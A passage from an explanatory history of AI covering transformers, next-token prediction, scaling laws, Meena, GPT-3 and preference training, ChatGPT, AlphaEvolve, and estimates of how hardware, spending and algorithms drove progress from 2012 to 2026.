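The table leaves out "slept" because a network learning to predict the next word must not see that word in advance. The program hides later words by giving them a weight of zero. It can still process every position in a training text at the same time, because the text is already complete. When the network writes a reply, it has to produce the words one by one.

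Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such comparisons side by side in each layer, so that one could link a pronoun to a name while another linked a verb to its object. They stacked six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. Attention by itself ignores word order, so they also added numbers that mark each word's position, to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

The transformer design also helps with vanishing gradients. In a recurrent network, a signal between two words 1,000 words apart passes through about 1,000 steps, whereas a transformer connects any two words in one step. A transformer also adds the input of each attention stage to that stage's output, which gives gradients a direct path back through the layers. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that these additions serve the same purpose as the gates in an LSTM. The main disadvantage is the amount of computation,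 because doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

The first transformers translated text. The larger of two models took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips. It scored 28.4 points for similarity to human translations on a standard English–German test. This was about two points more than the best earlier system, which had used more than three times as much compute. The better translations were useful, but the saving in compute mattered more for later work because it let researchers train on far more text.

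### What predicting the next word teaches

OpenAI used transformers to build large language models, starting with GPT in 2018 and the ten times larger GPT-2 in 2019. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of ordinary text. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that the text continues "The capital of Norway is" with "Oslo". The loss depends on how likely the model thought this was:

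probability of 50%: loss = −ln(0.5) = 0.69

probability of 1%: loss = −ln(0.01) = 4.61

Training adjusts the connections to reduce the average loss over billions of tokens. Researchers often convert this average into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that average. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

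A model can predict many tokens from grammar alone, but to reduce the loss further it has to learn other regularities. Knowing Norway's capital helps with the sentence above. Recognising that a text is a furious letter to an airline, or a forum post by a teenager, also helps the model predict the next word. It can therefore lower its loss by learning how different kinds of people write, including about smells, pain and embarrassment. Kapor had assumed in 2002 that a machine could not get such tacit knowledge by reading, because nobody had written it down.

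But a model learns only what improves its predictions. It will learn a mistake that many people repeat, and it may not learn a fact that appears once in a billion words, because that fact hardly affects the average loss. Training also rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true, which is one reason language models invent facts so fluently. This may do little harm in a Turing test, where the candidates can invent their life stories.

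### Scaling laws

In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published measurements of how the loss falls as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion connection strengths, or parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, they found:

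loss = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The loss is a logarithm, so small reductions in it matter. By this formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about each token) of about 10. A model with 175 billion parameters has a loss of 1.60 and a perplexity of about 5.

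Similar formulas held for the amounts of data and compute. Design details mattered little. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only about 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found instead that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which meant that GPT-3 had been too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

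These are laws only in the sense that they fit the measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model, because the slope can change from one range or kind of experiment to another. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Still, a company deciding whether to build a much larger model could now estimate how much better it would predict text. Most researchers at the AGI-09 conference had doubted that money could buy much progress, because they thought new ideas were missing. The scaling laws suggested that it could, at least in predicting text.

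### Meena and its human-rated score

Predicting text well does not guarantee good conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), published in the same month as the scaling laws, gave the best early evidence that models that predict text better also converse better. It described Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores. Unlike some older chatbots, Meena had no hand-written replies and no separate module for keeping track of the conversation.

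Adiwardana and colleagues asked people to judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific. If someone types that they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The score, called SSA, is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific. Without the second question, chatbots that give vague replies would score too high. To show this, the researchers wrote a simple program that answered "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. In a test with prepared conversations, 70% of its replies made sense but none were specific, so its SSA was only 35%.

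In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, the results were:

| Speaker | SSA |
|---|---|
| Humans | 86% |
| Meena, full version | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | 72% |
| Mitsuku and Cleverbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 31% |

Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test contest, five times, but Google tested the website version, which was not the one that had competed. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, was designed to keep users interested over months and to show empathy, qualities that SSA doesn't measure. The full version of Meena was the basic version with a filter and a better method of choosing among possible replies.

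Humans scored 97% for making sense but only 75% for being specific, since people are often vague too. Meena's SSA rose steadily as its perplexity fell, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA across versions of the model. The researchers suggested that better prediction alone might bring a chatbot up to the human score, though they did not know whether the trend would continue.

Meena could also be funny. When a user wrote that cows were smart, it replied that one had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences" and that horses go to "Hayvard". The researchers could not find this joke in the training data.

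A score of 79% is still far from a pass. The people who chatted with Meena knew that it was a chatbot and were not trying to expose it. SSA also measures one reply at a time, and Meena took in at most seven previous turns, so a judge could have exposed it by referring to something said earlier. The human conversations were between company volunteers who knew they were talking to people and so had no reason to ask odd questions. These conditions probably made the gap between Meena and humans look smaller than a determined judge would have found it.

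### GPT-3, instructions and preferences

Four months later OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 67 times as many as Meena. It had learned from about 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and encyclopaedia articles. A user could show it a new task by typing a few examples, such as three English words with their French translations. When the user added a fourth English word, GPT-3 would continue the pattern without any change to its connections.

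GPT-3 was built to continue whatever text it received, not to chat. If a user typed a question, it might add five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To get a conversation, people wrote the start of a script between two speakers and let GPT-3 continue it. The result could be very good for a few lines, but GPT-3 often drifted off the subject or wrote the user's lines as well.

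Researchers dealt with this by training the model further. In instruction tuning, they collect many examples of a request paired with a good response, and train the model to predict the response. The loss is the same as before, but the text now shows people doing what they were asked to do. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that a model tuned on dozens of tasks written this way also got better at following instructions for tasks left out of the tuning.

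Examples alone can't show a model which of two acceptable replies people like better. In March 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a version of GPT-3 called InstructGPT, which they had trained in three stages. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers used these for instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own replies to each of 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score such that:

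probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the language model wrote many new replies, the reward model scored them, and the training program made high-scoring replies more likely. The program also penalised the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without this penalty, the language model could write strange replies that the reward model overrated.

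The contractors preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. GPT-3 could often have produced a good answer, but its training hadn't made it likely to, so the preference doesn't show that the small model knew more.

Turing had warned that rewards and punishments carry little information. A choice between two replies conveys at most one bit, while a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can convey more than 15. The model therefore had to learn mostly by predicting the next token. Preferences could then steer it because it had already learned to write in many ways.

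### Why helpful models seem less human

The contractors at OpenAI looked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Such answers are often unlike what a stranger would type in a chat window. A stranger may make spelling mistakes, lose interest or hold unreasonable opinions, and is unlikely to know both how to adjust a recipe for twelve people and how to explain the French Revolution. A model trained on preferences politely writes a sonnet as soon as it is asked, whereas the candidate in Turing's sample dialogue declines.

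Companies also train their models to disclose that they are machines. A chatbot that does this fails a Turing test as soon as the judge asks whether it is a machine. The training that turned language models into useful products therefore to some extent made them worse at imitating people.

But tuning also made models better at following instructions, including instructions to play a particular person. Such a persona prompt might tell the model to write in lower case, keep its replies short and pretend to know nothing about chemistry. An untuned model can sound more like an ordinary person for a few lines but is harder to keep in character. It is hard to predict which effect is larger, and experimenters can only find out by testing models with and without a persona prompt.

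### LaMDA and ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, its successor to Meena, in May 2021. The largest version had 137 billion parameters and learned from 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and other web text, about 39 times as many as Meena. Raters now also judged whether a reply was interesting, whether it was safe, and whether reliable sources supported its factual claims. In a January 2022 paper, Romal Thoppilan and colleagues reported that making the model larger improved its conversation but did much less for its safety and factual accuracy. Improving those required further training on people's ratings, and the researchers also let the model use a search system and a calculator.

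In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Google disagreed and later dismissed him. Lemoine had known from the start that he was talking to a machine, so LaMDA hadn't passed a Turing test. The case showed how persuasive such a model could be to a sympathetic person over long conversations, but not that it could convince a suspicious judge.

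OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3, on 30 November 2022. It was trained by much the same method as InstructGPT. For the first stage, trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. ChatGPT involved little new science, but anyone could use it free in a web browser, and more than a million people signed up within five days. It could keep to a subject over many turns, admit a mistake and explain a joke. It also confidently stated false things, and its even, helpful tone soon became easy to recognise.

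### How far Kurzweil's plan came true

Under Kurzweil's 2002 plan, researchers would reverse-engineer the brain and the machine would then educate itself by reading. He was largely right about the reading. By 2020 language models had been trained on much of the public web, and copying a trained model's connection strengths copied everything it had learned.

The models needed far more reading than a human child, however. Suppose that a person hears or reads 50,000 words a day:

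50,000 words × 365 days × 20 years = 365 million words

Meena's 40 billion words are more than 100 times this amount, and Adiwardana and colleagues trained the model on the full set 164 times. Meena learned much less from each sentence than a person does, but made up for it by processing text extremely fast. Kurzweil had also expected machines to learn partly through having bodies and watching people, but the chatbots of 2020 to 2022 learned to talk about bodies from text alone.

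Brain scanning contributed almost nothing to this progress. The idea of a network of simple connected units came from neuroscience in the 1940s, and research on the visual system of cats inspired the type of network AlexNet belongs to. Both ideas were decades old when Kurzweil made his bet. Vaswani and colleagues justified the transformer by the small number of steps between distant words and by how well it ran on parallel chips. They did not derive it from a model of any brain region. The brain probably does not learn by backpropagation, at least not in the form engineers use.

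So the evidence counts against both Kurzweil's claim that the software would come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain and Allen and Greaves's argument that slow progress in neuroscience would hold the software back. Kurzweil was closer to the truth in 2011, when he wrote that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into the brain. His belief that self-organising methods would beat programming by hand also held up. Kapor's claim about tacit knowledge looks much weaker than it did in 2002. But a fluent chat about the smell of coffee doesn't show that the model could pass two hours of questioning by someone looking for what it lacked.

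### What became of evolutionary computing

Language models grew out of work on backpropagation, not evolutionary computing. Backpropagation has a large advantage for training networks because it calculates separately for each of a network's billions of connections whether to make it stronger or weaker, while an evolutionary search gets only one score for each candidate network. Some researchers have evolved connection strengths for networks that play video games, but the method takes far too much computation for learning from text.

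Evolutionary search helped design networks. In 2019 David So and two colleagues at Google started from the standard transformer, varied its parts, trained the variants and kept the best. *AutoTrans* (2020) notes that the resulting Evolved Transformer consistently beat the original at translation. It was also the basis of the chatbot Meena, though the evolved design helped only slightly, lowering perplexity from 10.7 to 10.2.

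The search also cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). A competing method that used gradients cost about $1,250 a run and gave slightly better results in three of four comparisons. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) describes a second evolutionary search, Primer, which found two simple improvements to the transformer in 2021. One was to square the output of certain units. If design details matter as little as the scaling laws suggest, such searches could never have improved models much.

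Evolutionary computing then came back in a different form, with language models supplying the variations. In the older systems, most random changes to a program broke it. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so it can propose changes that a programmer might try. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. The system keeps a database of programs and gives some of them to a language model, which writes new versions. An automatic evaluator runs and scores these, and the best go back into the database. The evolving program is often itself a search method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model, which takes a lot of computation to run, then designs a strategy that ordinary computers can carry out with little computation.

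Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve, which uses evolutionary search, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers on average 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres, and a faster calculation inside Google's language models cut their training time by 1%.

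The method has since spread. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has helped design Google's newest AI chips and solve several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and to all customers in July 2026, according to an announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) that was later updated. Outside Google, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies an open-source version to a problem about grids of ones and zeros in which certain patterns are forbidden. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) adapts the method to analyze maps and adds a way to supply specialist knowledge, which AlphaEvolve has only if someone includes it in the prompt.

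It is less clear how much of this success is due to evolution. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, though not AlphaEvolve itself. The most common change was to adjust a number in the program, but larger changes to its structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. In a typical run, the score made a lucky jump and then stayed flat, much like the plateaus of the 1990s. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was usually only about six changes from the starting point. The paper also cites work in which much simpler methods did as well. In many cases, then, the language model's existing knowledge probably matters more than the accumulation of small improvements that "evolution" suggests.

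All these systems still need an automatic score, and the lack of one was the main obstacle to evolving a conversation in 2002. The reward models of 2022 removed part of that obstacle, because they can score a reply in a fraction of a second. But they predict which answer people will find more helpful. To evolve a better imitation of a person, researchers would need a model that predicts which candidate a judge will call human, trained on the verdicts of judges as careful as those in the test.

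## What hardware, algorithms and money each contributed, 2012–2026

Between 2012 and 2025, the compute used in the largest known training runs grew about a billionfold. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations to train. Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. That is an average increase of roughly fivefold a year for 13 years.

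Cheaper chips, which Moravec and Kurzweil had expected to supply the computing power, explain only a small part of its growth. Companies also spent far more money on computing, and better algorithms and data produced better results from the same number of operations.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same rate. In July 2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, so growth in the largest runs may have slowed, although companies often don't disclose how much compute they use.

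Epoch AI's analysis of models from 2018 onwards found that chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing.

Epoch AI found that the price-performance of all AI chips bought between 2023 and 2025 rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. It hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's older analysis, *Trends in GPU price performance*, found a rise of about 40% a year, or a doubling every 2.07 years, for the graphics chips that AI researchers typically used.

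If compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times more compute than the year before, spending must grow about 3.4-fold a year. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had found slower growth, 2.6-fold a year, using the prices cloud companies charge to rent chips.

### Kurzweil's curve and actual prices

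These figures make it possible to check the curve that Kurzweil published in 2001. Epoch AI counts bit-operations, so a calculation with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training neural networks, counts as 16. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought:

1.4 × 10^12 × 1,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 8.8 × 10^13 calculations per second

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Chips actually sold | Formula too high by |
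|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^13 | about 340 times |
| End of 2025 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 8.8 × 10^13 | about 1,100 times |

The formula gives 8.8 × 10^13 for 2016, so real chips were more than nine years behind. Allowing for inflation since 2001 would roughly halve the gap. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full calculation, the chips would fall short by a factor of about 70. The gap is also widening, because Kurzweil expected the doubling time to shrink to 11 months by 2023 and that didn't happen.

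A blog post, *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, concludes the opposite, that Kurzweil's trend continued "essentially unabated" to 2023. The post adds one consumer graphics card to Kurzweil's chart. But that chart covers more than twenty powers of ten, so a card can sit a hundred times below the fitted curve and still look close to it.

Moravec's forecast has held up much better. In 1998 he expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s, and the figure for the end of 2025 is just short of that. The comparison is only approximate, because an instruction is not quite the same as a 16-bit calculation and Epoch AI's prices leave out the rest of the computer.

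At 49% a year, $1,000 would not buy the 10^16 calculations per second of Kurzweil's later brain estimate until about 2037, but ChatGPT was holding fluent conversations in 2022. The price of a personal machine mattered little because a company can train a model once on thousands of chips, then let millions of people share the machines that run it. This sharing also weakens Moravec's argument that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any human can do.

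### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much compute methods from different years need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They trained a copy of AlexNet, which got 79.1% of test photographs right within five guesses, and then trained newer networks until they did as well. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made the original training 11 times cheaper.

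The result depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. The copy of AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If Hernandez and Brown had stopped there, they would have found a 30-fold gain. The method also doesn't count doing something for the first time, which OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* describes as probably the larger part of conceptual progress.

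For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, could not retrain everything, so they collected published results for 231 models. They fitted a scaling law of this form:

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

The effective amounts are the real amounts multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. If a 2022 model predicts text better than its size and data would have allowed in 2016, the formula attributes the difference to better methods. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. They called the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and their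 data did not directly show a gain that large.

They also divided the improvement in predictions between the two causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. Larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5 to 40%.

This approach assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that they don't, and that a laboratory chooses how much data to use after seeing how well its methods work. If laboratories with the best methods feel less need for huge datasets, the formula underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. Controlled experiments had found a value of β, the exponent for data, about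 nine times as large as Ho and colleagues' estimate. Whitfill's first guess was therefore that Ho and colleagues had overstated the rate of progress ninefold, which would reduce it from threefold a year to about 13% a year. But the bias could run the other way if the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, and the experiments may differ from the published results for other reasons.

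### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured these gains more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the move from LSTM to transformer, multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9. Both figures are far below 22,000 at this small scale.

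They then compared LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformer's lead was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, so its advantage grows with the amount of compute. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they got:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
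| Other changes together | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row is the correction Hoffmann and colleagues made in 2022. The total is about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay of February 2026, describes a hypothetical world that adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only made it bigger. The transformer's lead over the LSTM keeps growing, so the usual statistics record steady algorithmic progress even though nobody is improving the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect in real models. The efficiency of transformers that activate only part of the network for each token grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

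The extrapolation is the weak point, because Gundlach and colleagues compared small models and extended the result across about five powers of ten, where a small error in the slope makes a large difference. They also note that hardly anyone has studied how best to scale up LSTMs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes a gain of more than 20,000-fold from the same paper, for a somewhat larger compute budget. Still, the transformer's advantage did grow with scale within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, so no simple yearly rate can describe it.

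### Better data

Some of the measured progress comes from better training text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data accounts for most of it, although he thought new algorithms had recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining public training methods from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from those years. The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, filtered by a program trained to select text that makes models better.

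Patel and Han found that, over six years, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ten easy tests 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but their joint figure of 1.57-fold a year gives only about 15-fold over the same period. They used at most 10^19 operations, and Grok 4 used tens of millions of times more. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from poor text without much harm, and that many improvements in methods helped mainly by stopping large training runs from failing.

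Broader tests give higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. It assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty, which puts models that never took the same test on one scale. Its main estimate of algorithmic progress was sixfold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. That guess includes progress in the training that follows next-word prediction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that the sources disagree by a factor of about ten.

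### Dividing up the growth

Compute and algorithms multiply each other's effects. If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and algorithms make each operation three times as useful, the result is the same as 13.5 times as much compute with the old algorithms. Researchers call this effective compute. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they can divide the growth into shares. Suppose that 1.4 of the 4.5 comes from better price-performance:

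cheaper hardware: ln 1.4 ÷ ln 13.5 = 13%

more spending and longer runs: ln (4.5 ÷ 1.4) ÷ ln 13.5 = 45%

algorithms: ln 3 ÷ ln 13.5 = 42%

In the latest figures, compute grows fivefold and price-performance 1.49-fold. The table uses five rates of algorithmic progress: 1.57-fold (Patel and Han), 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues), threefold (the rate people usually quote from the 2024 study of published models), sixfold (an estimate from broader tests) and tenfold (Ho's guess).

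| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute | Cheaper hardware | More spending and longer runs | Algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 8-fold | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| 2.1-fold | 10-fold | 17% | 51% | 32% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 10% | 31% | 59% |

(Rounding makes two rows add up to 101%.) *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the same three factors to get growth of about tenfold a year, an estimate it calls conservative.

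Cheaper hardware contributes less than a fifth in every row. Whether spending or algorithms contributed more depends on which estimate is right. Both sides of the old argument were partly wrong, because software had not stalled and the fall in computing prices that the optimists counted on contributed the least of the three. Cheaper hardware still mattered over longer periods. At 1.4-fold a year, price-performance rose about 80-fold between 2012 and 2025. Without that improvement, a company would have had to pay about 80 times as much for Grok 4.

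The single best check on these shares is a model that people have trained twice. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. By early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (more efficient use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

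On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 28% of the total, a larger share than in the table because the budget did not increase. The total is firm, but the essay's four factors are guesses chosen to fit it.

No such division can be exact, because the causes depend on one another. The transformer would have been a modest improvement if companies had not spent enough to train it at large scale, and the same money spent on LSTMs would have achieved much less. Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms, since many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore models algorithmic progress as partly a result of spending on compute. On that view, some of the share in the last column should be attributed to money.

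Some gains can also be counted under two headings. When a new chip can calculate with shorter numbers, engineers have to adapt the training method to use it, so the saving can be credited to hardware or software. A small model that learns from a larger model's answers needs little compute itself, but only because somebody has already paid to train the larger one.

### What the money bought

Sceptics who thought progress would need far more money were right about the amount. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars, add up to $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026 and price-performance kept to its trend, spending in 2026 would be about $330 billion. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee,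 has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, these would cost $39 billion. The same computing power in newer GB300 chips would cost about $17 billion.

However, the money came after the results, and mostly from companies. AlexNet and the first transformers needed only a few graphics chips. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. US government contracts for AI also grew, but only from about $150 million to $728 million.

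More money before 2012 would probably not have bought much computing that researchers knew how to use. The Roadrunner supercomputer of 2008 performed 10^15 operations a second, so in principle it could have done all of AlexNet's training in under ten minutes. What researchers lacked was a large labelled collection of photographs and the conviction that a deep network was worth training on it. GPT-3 was a different matter. A common rule puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

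6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.2 × 10^23 operations

Roadrunner would have needed ten years for that. So a lack of money did little to delay the first breakthrough, but nobody could have built the later language models without a lot of it.

Spending on AI chips alone exceeded $100 billion in 2025, even after adjusting for inflation, and it made a large difference because researchers had a method that kept improving as they enlarged it. The experts at the AGI-09 conference had expected even $100 billion a year to make little difference, because they thought the field was short of ideas and that the money would go to a few approaches. They were right that the money would be concentrated, since most of it went to one approach, and that a few people with good ideas matter a great deal. If Gundlach and colleagues are correct, a single design by eight researchers accounts for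 most of the algorithmic gains up to 2023, and it cost little to invent.

Companies also bought data, such as text and exercises, though they spent far less on it than on chips. *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that Surge AI, which supplies training data from human experts, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data.

### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

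In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argued that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and a general method that can use more computation, by searching or learning, eventually overtakes the hand-built one. The lesson is bitter because the researchers whose methods lost knew more about the subject. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

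Conversation fits this pattern well. Cyc and the prize-winning chatbots depended on what people had written into them, and large language models overtook both by learning from text. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had merely moved into the design of networks and the choice of training data. Later measurements partly support him. LSTMs and transformers are both general learning methods, but transformers gain far more from extra compute, and a researcher couldn't use Sutton's rule to choose between them. Patel and Han's result also shows how much depends on people deciding which text is worth learning from. Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation, but since 2012 that has contributed less than companies' willingness to pay.

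Another explanation, which Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), is that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a better idea exists. Ordinary processors were poorly suited to neural networks, and the method made little progress for decades until researchers began using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team trained a network of similar size on three computers with graphics chips. Hooker feared that chips designed specially for today's networks would make it even harder to test a different idea fairly.

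The transformer seems to be a clear winner of the hardware lottery, since its inventors chose a design that keeps parallel chips busy, but that can't be the only reason for its success. When Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM by counting operations rather than hours, it still won by a growing margin. Hooker could answer that this comparison favours the transformer, because thousands of people have spent years tuning transformers and almost nobody has tuned large LSTMs. Her argument is hard to test because nobody knows how well the neglected methods would have done with the same effort.

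It explains the fate of evolutionary computing less well. Unsuitable hardware was not the main obstacle, because an evolutionary search can easily use many processors, each testing a different candidate. For conversation, the method lacked an automatic way to score candidates, and different hardware would not have provided one. Sutton's essay has a similar gap, because evolutionary search is also a general method that can use almost unlimited computation.

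## Turing tests and disputed passes, 1991–2024

Public Turing tests began in 1991, when no program could talk sensibly about whatever a judge brought up. For more than twenty years, most entrants relied on patterns and replies that programmers had written by hand, but some still fooled many judges. The large language models that researchers tested in 2023 and 2024 did much better, but mostly in two-party tests, which are usually easier for the machine.

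### ELIZA and PARRY

Many of the tricks in these contests came from ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, he named it after Eliza Doolittle, the character in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions.

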